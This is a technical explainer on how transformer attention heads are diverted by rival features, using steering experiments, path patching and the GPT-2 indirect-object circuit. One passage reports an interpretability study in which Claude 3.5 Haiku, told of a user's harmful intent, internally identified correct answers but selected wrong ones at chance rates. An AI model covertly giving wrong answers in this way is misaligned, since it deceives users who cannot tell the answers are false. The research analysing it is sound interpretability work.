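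Liu and Deng used the asymmetry to define two roles that a feature can have in the next layer's attention. They calculated the score of every feature as a query with every feature as a key, then applied softmax to each query's row, as if the whole dictionary were one enormous prompt. A query specialist gives more than 95% of its simulated attention to ten keys in at least one head. A key hub receives, in at least one head, an average of more than 25% of the attention of the ten queries that attend to it most. Averaged across layers, the shares were:

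| Model | Query specialists | Key hubs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 39.54% | 2.90% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 53.82% | 6.15% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.75% | 0.85% |

The columns aren't directly comparable, because Liu and Deng deliberately made the standard for hubs stricter. When they lowered it from 25% to 5%, the share of hubs in Gemma-2-9B rose to 27.31%.

Key hubs are plausible rivals when a token loses attention, since they attract many different queries. But their effect on a typical later token is small. When Liu and Deng removed a hub from a real prompt, the average attention that later tokens gave to its position usually changed by between 0.0001 and 0.003. This average covers every later token, typically 50 to 80 of them, so it could hide a large change at the few whose queries match the hub.

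### What the weights leave open

The weights determine how strongly two features match and what each would write, so an analyst can use them to list possible rivals without running the model. Two features compete only in text where both are active at positions the destination can attend to and the destination has a query that matches them.

Some highly ranked pairs may never occur together. In the "If … then" example, a second key feature, for "Both", matches most strongly with a feature for the fragment "én" and with two that appear to represent positions 69 and 81. The test texts were 64 tokens long, so these position features could not have been active in them.

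A key's share of attention also depends on how many keys it competes with. If one key has a score of 3 and all others have a score of zero, it receives half the attention in a prompt with 20 other tokens, but only 0.12% against a dictionary of 16,384 features. Liu and Deng note that only a few hundred features might be active in a real run, so their simulation is much stricter than a prompt. They suspect that Llama has fewer specialists and hubs partly because its dictionary is twice as large as Gemma-2-9B's. But doubling the number of equal competitors raises the score a key needs to keep its share by only $\ln 2 = 0.69$, so this may account for little of the difference.

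Their other explanation is that an autoencoder with a larger dictionary may split one direction between several features, each with only part of the original match. If two features at R each contributed +2 instead of G contributing +4, neither would match F more strongly than T's own feature does. A search that compared features one at a time would find no rival, but together the two would take just as much attention from T as G would.

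A token can also attract attention through one feature and write through another. Friedman and colleagues describe an output feature that is active after an adjective. The head attends to the previous token because of its position, but what it copies depends on the token's meaning. A search for a single feature that both attracts attention and has a negative value score would miss a rival that uses separate features for these roles.

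In the first layer, an analyst can translate input features into words fairly directly, because each token starts from its own fixed vector. By later layers, earlier heads and MLPs have changed the residual stream, so a rival may not correspond to any particular word. Friedman and colleagues suggest building later rules from earlier ones, but the lists grow longer with each layer, and any description that ignores the MLPs is incomplete. An analyst can instead run the model on texts that contain the skip-gram pattern and separate those where the output feature is active from those where it isn't. The analyst can then check which candidate rivals are active only in the second group.

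## Confirming that a rival took the attention

Searching the weights or decomposing the scores can suggest that G took T's attention, but neither proves that the model's answer depends on G. To test this dependence, an experimenter changes only what G adds to the attention scores, keeps the values fixed, and checks whether the weights and the answer both change as predicted.

### Steering only the key or the query

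A source's key and value normally come from the same residual-stream vector, but an experimenter can edit the vector for the key and leave the one for the value alone. If G has activation $a_G$ and direction $u_G$, the edited head computes

$$k_R' = W_K\left(x_R + (\alpha - 1)\,a_G u_G\right), \qquad v_R' = W_V\,x_R.$$

With $\alpha = 1$ nothing changes, with $\alpha = 0$ G is gone from the key, and a negative $\alpha$ reverses its effect. Researchers call this kind of edit steering. In the running example, R's score becomes $1 + 4\alpha$, so we can calculate the result before running the model:

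| α | R's score | Weights of T, R, B | Head's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 0.002, 0.997, 0.001 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.114, 0.844, 0.042 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0.422, 0.422, 0.155 | 0.84 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.665, 0.090, 0.245 | 1.33 |
| −1 | −3 | 0.730, 0.002, 0.268 | 1.46 |

The right answer should gain 1.10 logits as $\alpha$ falls from 1 to 0, and only 0.13 more as it falls to −1. T's weight should stay at 2.72 times B's, because neither score changes. If that ratio changes, the edit has affected something other than R's score.

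Steering the query is a less specific test of a rival, because it changes the score of every source. Removing F from the query sets all three scores to zero, so each source gets a third of the attention and the head adds 0.67. Reversing F gives T, R and B attention weights of 0.260, 0.035 and 0.705, and the head adds 0.52. R loses attention both times, but T does not return to 0.665 in either case, because F also matched the query to T.

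Any large edit may disturb a model, so the experimenter should also steer a feature of similar size that has no predicted effect on the scores. Lee and colleagues used this kind of control when they swapped random components between keys.

### Weakening and adding matches

Kamath and colleagues steered queries and keys in Claude 3.5 Haiku to test the explanations they had reached by QK attribution. In the "Aunt Sally" experiment, they suppressed the "name of aunt or uncle" features in the keys, trying a range of steering strengths, and this stopped the model from repeating "Sally". They left the values at *Sally* unchanged, so the heads could still have copied the name if they had attended there. The experiment therefore confirms that the key features helped attract the attention. But it doesn't test whether a rival took the attention, because it weakens the match at the source that the answer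 depends on, which corresponds to lowering T's score in the running example.

Intervening on the queries gave a similar result with a French prompt. The model completes *Le contraire de "petit" est "* ("The opposite of 'small' is") with "grand", and a small group of heads turns features for "small" into features for "large". When the researchers inhibited "opposite" features in these heads' queries, "grand" became much less likely, and the model began to predict "petit" or near-synonyms such as "peu" and "faible". Inhibiting "adjective" features in the keys had a similar but smaller effect.

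For the multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, Kamath and colleagues steered the "correct answer" feature in the keys in three ways:

1. They weakened it at option B, the right answer.
2. They weakened it at option B and added it at option A.
3. They weakened it at option B and added it at option C.

They steered every token from the start of one option's content to the start of the next option's and tracked how the model's answer changed. They consider the mechanism validated.

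The second and third edits create a rival at a place the experimenter chooses. But option B's own score also falls, so it would have lost attention even without the rival. Suppose the three options have scores of 1, 3 and 1, and the feature is worth 2 points. Weakening option B alone leaves each option with a third of the attention. Adding the feature at option A as well gives A 79%. If the experimenter adds it at A but leaves option B alone, the two tie at 47% each. This edit is the stricter test of a rival, because option B can lose attention only through the softmax denominator.

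The "correct answer" feature may not be the main mechanism in other models either. The LessWrong post *correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice* describes tests of Llama 3 models on prompts that put the options before the question. Causal masking prevents an option's tokens from containing information about a later question, so no feature there can mark the option as correct. Llama 3.1-70B-Instruct still answered 91.8% of a set of easy science questions correctly in this order, compared with 98.6% in the usual order.

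The post also compares the heads that together produce 80% of the direct effect on the right answer. In three combinations of model and question type, the lists for the two prompt orders were nearly identical, and the top heads ranked the same. This is evidence that the model answers both kinds of prompt in a similar way, but it isn't conclusive. The same heads could use a "correct answer" feature when there is one and a different match when there isn't, a possibility raised in the post. Key-only steering could help settle this. If the feature matters only when the question comes first, removing it should change the answers to those prompts only.

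### Turning one group of heads off and another on

Kamath and colleagues' strongest intervention used the prompt *The color of a banana is yellow?* From their decomposition, they predicted that "yellow" in the query would make the concordance heads attend to "banana", and that "red" would make the discordance heads attend to it. They kept the prompt unchanged and edited only these heads' queries, strengthening one "red" feature and weakening one "yellow" feature.

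With moderate steering, the concordance heads attended less from "yellow" to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the model's answer changed from "Yes" to "No". A general disturbance of the model could have produced a wrong answer, but would be unlikely to shift the two groups' attention in the predicted opposite directions.

Kamath and colleagues also scaled the output of individual heads. Scaling a single concordance or discordance head could be enough to change the answer, and scaling several together had a stronger effect. These edits act after the head has divided its attention, so they test whether the head's output matters, not why it attended where it did. Together, these edits and the query edits test both steps from the feature to the answer.

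Changing "No" to "Yes" through the concordance heads took stronger steering than changing "Yes" to "No" through the discordance heads. Kamath and colleagues suggest that several concordance heads may each check a different aspect of a statement, and that the model answers "Yes" only if every check succeeds. A person can similarly reject 24 × 4 = 1023331 from the size of the number alone.

When the steering acts on attention scores, softmax could also cause an asymmetry, because a source that starts with less attention needs a larger score increase to reach the same share. A difference in steering strength is therefore hard to interpret without the starting attention weights.

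### Weakening the wrong option

A later experiment came closer to testing a rival directly. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), a collection of preliminary results, reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all 129 two-option multiple-choice questions correctly. When the researchers added a statement before each question, suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about chance.

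In about 93% of cases, the "correct answer" feature was more active on the right option than on the wrong one, so the model still seemed to identify the right option internally. But the heads that normally select the answer no longer attended reliably to the right option. This ruled out the possibility that the heads selected the right option and a later layer reversed the choice.

QK attribution identified a "refuse-and-redirect" query feature that is active when the model detects harm in a request and offers an alternative. This feature had a strong negative match with "harm detection" features in the keys, 3.4 standard deviations below the mean for 1,000 random pairs of features. Its match with the "correct answer" feature was negligible, so the refusal feature seems to add a separate penalty to the scores and leave the usual match in place.

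Steering negatively on the refusal feature restored accuracy to 93%. Restricting the edit to the queries of some middle-layer heads gave the same result, and the heads' attention shifted back towards the correct option. Most of the harmful statement's effect therefore depended on the refusal feature's input to these heads' queries.

The researchers also steered the "harm detection" feature at the options. Since only the difference between the two options' scores matters, removing a penalty from the right option should help as much as adding an equal penalty to the wrong one. But weakening the feature at the right option didn't consistently restore the correct answers, while strengthening it at the wrong option raised accuracy to 81%.

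The second edit weakens the rival and leaves the features at the right option alone, which is the same kind of change as lowering R's score to restore T's weight. It is good evidence that the right option had been losing to the rival. However, it required steering in more layers, and earlier ones, than the edit to the refusal feature, so it may have changed more than the keys of the answer-selecting heads.

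One explanation Anthropic considers for the asymmetry is that several harm-related features together lower the right option's score. If three features each subtract 1 point, removing one recovers only a third of the loss. But an experimenter can subtract all 3 points from the wrong option by strengthening a single feature there. The parts of the residual stream that the features don't capture also interacted with the refusal feature, so the feature-based account of the right option's score is incomplete.

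### Compensation by later heads

In the "Aunt Sally" experiment, Kamath and colleagues had to steer roughly 3–10% of the model's heads to get the effect. They suspect that when one head stops attending to *Sally*, a later head starts attending there instead, which they call the "hydra head" effect. Similarly, in *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues had found that when they removed one attention layer from a language model, another layer compensated.

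Kamath and colleagues then froze the attention patterns of the heads they weren't steering, and found that they needed to steer fewer than half as many heads to produce the same effect. So more than half of the steering had been necessary only because other heads changed where they attended. The researchers left a detailed study of this for later.

Compensation by a later head can also hide a rival's effect. Suppose the running example has a later head that copies the right answer from T only when that answer is weak in the residual stream. With G active, the first head adds 0.23 logits and the later one adds 1.20. When the experimenter removes G from R's key, the first head adds 1.33, but the later head attends elsewhere and adds only 0.20. The total rises from 1.43 to 1.53, so the edit appears to recover only 0.10 logits, although it recovered 1.10 in the first head. If the experimenter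 also freezes the later head's attention pattern at its original weights, the total rises by the full 1.10.

If steering doesn't change the answer, the experimenter should first check the attention weights in the steered heads, then repeat the test with the other heads' patterns frozen.

| Weights in the steered heads | Answer with other patterns free | Answer with other patterns frozen | Likely explanation |
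|---|---|---|---|
| Don't move | Doesn't change | Doesn't change | The feature doesn't control these weights, or the steering was too weak |
| Move as predicted | Doesn't change | Changes | Other heads compensated by attending elsewhere |
| Move as predicted | Doesn't change | Doesn't change | These weights don't matter for the answer, or something else replaced their effect |

Steering the right feature too weakly can look like steering the wrong one. Suppose G added 10 points to R's score instead of 4, raising it to 11. Removing half of G would lower the score to 6, but T would still get only 4.7% of the attention. Removing all of G would return T's share to 66.5%. A test at a single strength could easily miss G's effect, so it is better to steer over a range of strengths, as Kamath and colleagues did.

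In the third row of the table, something else can replace the effect in several ways. Another head in the same layer may already be copying the same information, so the experimenter has to steer both heads together. MLPs can also respond to the edit. McGrath and colleagues found that late MLPs tend to lower the logit of the most likely token. If an edit strengthens the right answer, these layers may push it back down, and freezing attention patterns doesn't prevent this.

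A difference between the free and frozen results can come from other heads compensating for the edit or from a genuine effect that passes through their patterns, because freezing removes both. To establish compensation, the experimenter has to check that, after the edit, particular heads began to attend to the same source or to another copy of the same information.

### Inserting a distracting token

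An experimenter can also test a rival by adding it to the text. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues did this in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025), which studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides when to start a new line in fixed-width text. Their main prompt has lines of up to about 50 characters. Its last line has reached 42 characters and ends with "also called". The next word should be "aluminum", but it needs ten more characters and doesn't fit, so the model predicts a newline with a probability of 0.79.

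This prediction depends on how wide the earlier lines were. Some heads attend from each newline to the previous one, which helps the model count the characters between them. Other heads then compare that width with the number of characters in the current line.

Gurnee and colleagues looked for other texts in which the counting heads behaved differently, and found git diffs, which record changes to computer code. In these diffs, heads that normally attend from a newline to the previous newline can attend to the string "@@" instead. Git diffs use "@@" as a delimiter, so it may be a sensible place to start counting from.

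This suggested that "@@" might draw these heads' attention away in text where it has no such meaning. The researchers inserted it into the aluminum prompt without changing the length of the line. The heads that had attended from newline to newline now also attended to "@@", and the model no longer predicted the newline as before.

Almost any odd insertion might confuse a model, so a further experiment tested 180 different pairs of characters at the same two positions. Most pairs had a moderate effect on the newline's probability, and the newline usually remained the top prediction. Half of the pairs repeated a single character, and their effect was not clearly different from that of the other pairs.

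Only a few pairs besides "@@" substantially disrupted the prediction: ">>", "}}", ";|", "||", a double backtick, and a backtick followed by a comma. Most of them look like code or delimiters. Across all the pairs, the effect on the newline's probability correlated with how much the inserted characters diverted the counting heads' attention.

An experiment that changes the text needs a comparison set of this kind. When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", one head's attention fell from 0.87 to 0.08. They also tried Zambia's capital, Lusaka, which gave a similar 0.10, and the other 51 African countries, which gave a median of 0.27. Much of the fall therefore happened with many other countries too, and only the rest was specific to Zambia.

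The correlation in the line-breaking experiment is consistent with "@@" taking attention from the newline, but it doesn't prove that the loss of attention caused the error. Characters such as "}}" might also lead the model to treat the text as code, which would change its line-break predictions through other heads. Key-only steering could test this by removing whatever draws the counting heads to the inserted characters. If the newline prediction recovered while the characters stayed in the text, the counting heads' attention to them must have contributed to the error.

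### What the insertion leaves mixed together

The insertion may have disrupted the prediction because the heads read less from the newline, or because they read something misleading from "@@". Both probably matter, because a newline isn't an empty attention sink for these heads.

Some first-layer heads use attention to the previous newline to count the characters in the current line. Each head attends to the newline for a certain number of tokens, $s$, and then spreads its attention over up to $r$ recent tokens. Gurnee and colleagues found that a head attending fully to the newline writes an estimate of about $4s$ characters, because tokens average about four characters. A head that gives the newline no attention writes about $4(s + r)$. With $s = 5$ and $r = 10$, the estimate would rise from 20 to 60 characters just because attention had left the newline. The model measures the width of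 earlier lines with a partly different set of heads, so the same formula may not apply there.

There is also evidence that "@@" contributes information of its own. When Gurnee and colleagues asked the model directly to compare the lengths of two lines, inserting "@@" into one of them affected its answer, whichever order the choices came in. But if the text after "@@" was already longer than the other line, the model chose the other line as the shorter one, as we would expect if it measured the line from "@@" onwards.

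We can separate the two effects in the running example by treating R as an inserted token. Before the insertion, T and B have weights of 0.731 and 0.269, and the head adds 1.46 to the right answer. R has a score of 5 and would contribute −0.5 if it received all the attention. Inserting it lowers the head's contribution to −0.19, a loss of 1.66.

Deleting R would recover the whole loss, and so would steering its key until it received no attention, so neither test shows how much of the loss came from attention taken from T and how much from R's own contribution to the head's output. To separate the two, an experimenter can return to the original prompt and give T and B the weights they had after the insertion, 0.114 and 0.042, without adding anything for R. The head then contributes 0.23, so 1.23 of the loss came from attention taken from T and the remaining 0.42 came from R's own contribution.

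| Run | Weights of T, R, B | Head's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 0.731, absent, 0.269 | 1.46 |
| Original prompt with the reduced weights | 0.114, absent, 0.042 | 0.23 |
| Prompt with R inserted | 0.114, 0.844, 0.042 | −0.19 |

The weights in the middle row add up to only 0.156 because the patch deliberately leaves out R's contribution, which had the other 0.844. In an ordinary pattern patch, a total below 1 would be a mistake. For "@@", the same patch would give the earlier newline its reduced weight in the original prompt and add nothing for the inserted characters. If the model still failed to predict the newline, the lost attention would be enough to explain the error. If the prediction recovered, the error would depend on what the heads copied from "@@".

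## How a model stops attending to a repeated name

Given the prompt *When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to*, GPT-2 small predicts "Mary". Both names are easy to copy, so the model has to attend to the name that occurs once instead of the one that occurs twice. This task, indirect object identification (IOI), became a standard test for tracing methods after Wang and colleagues' *Interpretability in the Wild* showed how GPT-2 small does it. Several groups have since studied the same circuit, so we can trace one case of suppression back from the copied name to what causes it.

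### From the answer back to the query

Wang and colleagues generated prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. We'll call the correct name Mary and the repeated name John in every prompt. Across 100,000 prompts, Mary's logit was 3.56 higher than John's on average, and it was higher in 99.3% of them.

Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 do most of the copying. (The first number is the layer and the second is the head, both counted from zero.) At the final "to", they give Mary an average attention weight of 0.59. Their OV matrices copy names in general. When the researchers passed a name's vector through these matrices alone, the name was among the top five predicted words more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They would copy "John" if they attended to John, so the model's answer depends on which name they attend to.

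Causal masking limits what can direct them to Mary. Both names in the opening clause come before the second "John", so their keys can't contain any information about the repetition. That information can reach the scores of these two names only through the query at "to". To find the heads that supply it, the researchers used path patching:

1. Run the original prompt, then run the same sentence with three unrelated names, so that no name repeats. Save the output of every head in both runs.
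2. Run the original prompt again with every head's output frozen, except for one earlier head, which gets its output from the three-name sentence.
3. Record the queries that the copying heads would form at "to" in this run.
4. Run the original prompt once more, replace only those queries, and measure the logit difference.

Changing a query at the last position can't change the keys or values at the names, so this test also shows that any effect starts with a change in the copying heads' attention weights.

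Four heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) caused a significant drop in the logit difference, averaged over more than 200 pairs of prompts. When the researchers patched all four together, the copying heads attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". The researchers called these four heads "S-inhibition heads", where S stands for the subject, John.

Removing the copying heads would have given a misleading result. When Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of all three heads with averages, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. Later work found the same kind of compensation in other models.

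### Lowering one score to raise another weight

In the earlier examples, a rival's score rose and T lost attention, but here the rival's score falls and T gains attention. T is "Mary", R is the first "John" and B is the first token of the text. Suppose that without the four heads' signal, both names have a score of 3 and B has a score of 2. The signal changes the query so that John's score falls to 1.

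| Source | Score without the signal | Weight | Score with the signal | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary | 3 | 0.422 | 3 | 0.665 |
| John | 3 | 0.422 | 1 | 0.090 |
| First token | 2 | 0.155 | 2 | 0.245 |

Mary's score is the same in both runs, but her weight rises by 0.243 because John's term in the softmax denominator shrinks. The first token gets the remaining 0.089 of the attention John lost. Even if John's score fell to minus infinity, Mary's weight would reach only $0.422/(1 - 0.422) = 0.731$, because the first token would still receive the rest. By contrast, a token whose own score rises can take almost all of a head's attention.

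Suppose the head adds at most 2 logits to whichever name it attends to. Without the signal, it adds 0.84 to each name and favours neither. With the signal, it adds 1.33 to "Mary" and 0.18 to "John", a difference of 1.15. The signal causes the head's entire preference, but a frozen-pattern attribution would assign +1.33 to Mary, −0.18 to John and nothing to the signal.

A frozen-pattern attribution of GPT-2 small would credit the copying heads for carrying "Mary" to the output. It would also detect heads 10.7 and 11.10, which lower the logits of the names they attend to, because this suppression is on the OV side. The four S-inhibition heads would get credit only for what they contribute through values, not for changing the copying heads' queries. Replacing the second "John" with "Mary" would make "John" the right answer, but the second "John" would also lose credit because much of its influence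 runs through those queries.

### Which name and which position

The S-inhibition heads get their information from the second "John", to which they give an average of 0.51 of their attention at the token "to". Wang and colleagues found that these heads pass on a token signal, which identifies the repeated name, and a position signal, which identifies where the name first appeared.

To separate the signals, the researchers took the four heads' outputs from altered prompts and inserted them into the original run. Replacing all the names at random, for example, makes the token signal irrelevant but keeps the position signal. Exchanging the two names in the opening clause reverses the position signal but keeps the token signal. These were the resulting logit differences between Mary and John:

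| Token signal | Position signal points to John | Position signal points to Mary |
|---|---|---|
| John | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| An unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Mary | 1.77 | −3.16 |

The effects of the two signals are roughly additive. If $p$ is 1 when the position signal points to John and −1 when it points to Mary, and $t$ is 1, 0 or −1 for the three rows, the logit difference is about $2.31p + 0.99t$. With both signals reversed, the model favoured "John" almost as strongly as it had favoured "Mary", and the copying heads attended to the first "John". The position signal has a larger effect than the identity signal, so the heads mostly pass on a position in the text.

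The pointer seems to be relative, since lengthening the start of the sentence while keeping the distance between the two Johns the same left the logit difference almost unchanged at 3.57. The pointer originates at the second "John", where two heads attend back to the first "John" and two others attend to the token after it. Replacing these heads' outputs with ones that carried altered position signals produced at least 88% of the drop in logit difference caused by patching the S-inhibition heads. Changing the repeated name but not its position produced less than 8% of that drop.

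If the model avoids whichever name repeats, repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors. Inserting a sentence such as *Mary had a good day* before the final clause reduced the logit difference from 3.55 to 1.23, and the model ranked "John" above "Mary" on 23.4% of prompts instead of 0.7%. When the inserted sentence mentioned John instead, the difference rose slightly to 3.64, so an extra sentence alone doesn't cause the errors. In the prompts that repeated "Mary", the S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", as expected if the model was now avoiding that name too. But the researchers didn't fully work out what happens in these prompts.

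### A channel with one dimension

The outputs of the S-inhibition heads are vectors with 768 entries, but very little of each vector matters to the copying heads. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, looked for the important part in the model's weights. They measured how much of what an earlier head can write is readable by a later head's QK side, using the composition score

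$$\frac{\lVert W_{OV}^\top W_{QK}\rVert}{\lVert W_{OV}\rVert\,\lVert W_{QK}\rVert},$$

where $W_{OV}$ belongs to the earlier head, $W_{QK}$ to the later one, and the norm is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. For whole heads, the score was too noisy to be useful. Pairs known to work together didn't reliably score higher than random pairs.

Splitting each OV matrix into its 64 singular components, each of which writes along a single direction, made the connections between heads much clearer. One component of head 8.6 had a composition score with copying head 9.9 five standard deviations above the average. In each of the four S-inhibition heads, one or two components stood out in this way.

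Merullo and colleagues then removed one component at a time and measured the inhibition score, which is Mary's attention weight minus the first John's. In the running example, the signal raises this score from 0 to 0.575. Removing the component with the highest composition score usually lowered the inhibition score by 7–14%, but made little difference in head 7.3. These effects are modest, but each edit changed only one of a head's 64 components and left the other three heads intact.

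In a stronger test, the researchers replaced the entire output of head 8.10 with a multiple of one component's direction, using 100 prompts with Mary first and 100 with John first. Head 9.9 avoided either the first or the second name depending on which way they moved the multiple, regardless of which name was repeated. Random heads and other components had no such effect. The inserted vector came from the model's weights and contained no information about the prompt, so a single number was enough to determine which position head 9.9 avoided.

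To check whether redirecting attention also changes the answer, Merullo and colleagues patched the channel between closely matched IOI prompts. On average, the patch removed 97.5% of the logit difference, but it made the model choose the other name on only 35% of prompts. On the same two measures, an earlier baseline scored −8% and 0%, and a direction trained for this purpose scored 111.5% and 45.1%.

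A patch that removes about 100% of the difference leaves the model nearly undecided on average, so the patch often doesn't change the answer. Wang and colleagues removed 128% of the difference by reversing the position signal in the whole outputs of the four heads. Their prompts were different, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the narrow channel contains most of the position signal.

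The same channel helps GPT-2 small with longer lists. Merullo and colleagues wrote prompts that name several objects and then repeat all but one, so that the missing object should come next. One component could direct head 9.9 only to the first or last object. Three components together, two from head 8.6 and one from 7.9, could direct it to objects in between. Each position in the list had its own region in the three-dimensional space defined by these components. The regions started to break up at around nine or ten objects.

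When the researchers set the three components to the region for the right answer, accuracy with three objects rose from 64% to 86%. With eight objects it rose to about 51%, roughly what the unedited model achieved with four. The edit requires knowing the correct answer, so it isn't a practical repair. But it shows that the model often fails at this task because the signal points to the wrong object, even though the later heads could have found the right one.

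### Attention to the first token

In the running example, the first token gained some of the attention that John lost. If the first token's score had been 6 instead of 2, lowering John's score would have raised Mary's weight only from 0.045 to 0.047. Suppressing a name therefore helps only if the copying head isn't already giving most of its attention to the first token.

Using ACC on IOI prompts, Franco and Crovella found the control signals behind attention sinks at the source token in GPT-2 and at the destination token in Gemma-2 2B. In GPT-2 the source is the first token, whose state can't depend on later words, so the signal is the same whichever name repeats. A signal at the destination can depend on the whole prompt, so in Gemma the query could in principle control both whether a head copies anything and which name it copies.

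### The order of the names

The original account averages over many prompts and so describes a single circuit for the task. Franco and colleagues used ACC++ to trace a separate circuit for each prompt that the model answered correctly.

They compared circuits by listing each one's connections, along with the singular directions those connections used, and measuring how much the lists overlapped. The prompts combined 15 wordings with two name orders. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two clear groups, one for prompts with the right name first and the other for prompts with the repeated name first. Wording made no clear difference. In Pythia-160M, the circuits formed many smaller groups based on wording instead.

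Many of the signals in GPT-2 small are similar for both name orders, but those reaching the query of head 9.9 have a negative cosine similarity between the two orders. This fits Merullo and colleagues' finding that opposite ends of one direction in head 8.10 suppress opposite positions. The two results come from different methods, one starting from the weights and the other from individual prompts. However, a change of sign can't account for the whole difference between the groups, because the grouping depends on which connections and directions a circuit uses.

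Franco and colleagues examined one representative prompt from each group. In *Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to*, the correct name, Kelly, comes second. Four heads add a feature to "Kelly" that a language model labelled "second item in a parallel pair". Head 8.6 writes the same feature at "to", and head 9.9 matches the two. In *While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to*, the correct name, Justin, comes first, and the signals have vaguer labels about parallel or repeated structure.

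"Inhibition" may not be the right word for what the first of these circuits does. Franco and colleagues say that head 8.6 suppresses "Jack", but a match between "to" and "Kelly" would raise Kelly's score. We can't tell which happened from the relative weights of the two names, because they depend only on the difference between the scores. In the running example, raising Mary's score from 3 to 5 gives her 7.39 times John's weight, and so does lowering John's from 3 to 1.

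The first token's attention weight can help show whether John's score fell or Mary's rose. The weight rises from 0.155 to 0.245 in the first case and falls to 0.042 in the second. This test works only if the query change doesn't affect the first token's score, which an analyst would have to check by decomposing that score. Until someone does this for both name orders, it's safest to say that the four heads lower John's score relative to Mary's.

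### What other models share

Models seem to share the general parts of this circuit more than the details. Franco and colleagues traced IOI prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese in the multilingual model mGPT. The same components appeared across languages, but some of their signals were specific to one language. Circuits grouped first by name order and then by language, and more closely related languages had more similar circuits. The correlation between circuit distance and linguistic distance was 0.83 for syntax and 0.88 for ancestry, and the values were similar in Gemma-2 2B. Franco and colleagues call this result suggestive because four languages give only six pairs.

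Even within the GPT-2 family, the circuit changes with size. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, Wang and colleagues again found a small set of heads that directly affected the answer, but some attended to neither name.

Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, tested three models with about a billion active parameters: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. In each, Xu used attention patterns to select heads that resembled those in GPT-2 small, then replaced the selected heads' outputs with averages. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

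| Model | Accuracy before | Heads attending to the repeated name removed | Heads attending to the right name removed | Previous-token heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 90.4% | −33 | +7 | −82 |
| OLMo 1B | 87.8% | −32 | −17 | +6 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 58.6% | +1 | −18 | +26 |

Heads that attend to the repeated name matter in both Pythia and OLMo. Removing random heads from the same layers reduced accuracy by 4.4 and 6.6 points on average. In OLMoE, removing the selected heads didn't reduce accuracy, but it cut the average logit difference between the two names from 3.95 to 0.95, an effect that accuracy alone would not have revealed.

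The most important group of heads differed in each model. In Pythia, it was the heads that attend to the previous token. Removing the heads that attend to the right name helped slightly, but when Xu removed them together with the heads that attend to the repeated name, accuracy fell to 37.6% and the model began to favour the wrong name. These two groups may therefore partly compensate for each other, so removing only one can make it seem less important than it is.

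Xu's results for GPT-2 small conflict with earlier ones. Xu reports that the model gets only 13% of IOI prompts right and prefers the right name to the repeated one 57% of the time. Wang and colleagues found that it preferred the right name 99.3% of the time, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7%. The three billion-parameter models prefer the right name on nearly every prompt, so the problem may be limited to the GPT-2 run, but the other figures still need independent confirmation.

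Even if the experiments hold up, they don't show that these heads suppress the repeated name by redirecting later heads' attention. A head that attends to "John" could change a later head's query, as in GPT-2 small, or it could directly lower the logit of "John". Xu describes the heads in OLMo as lowering the repeated name's logit, which is compatible with either mechanism. Removing a head's whole output disables both mechanisms, so telling them apart would require patching only the later heads' queries, as Wang and colleagues did in GPT-2 small.
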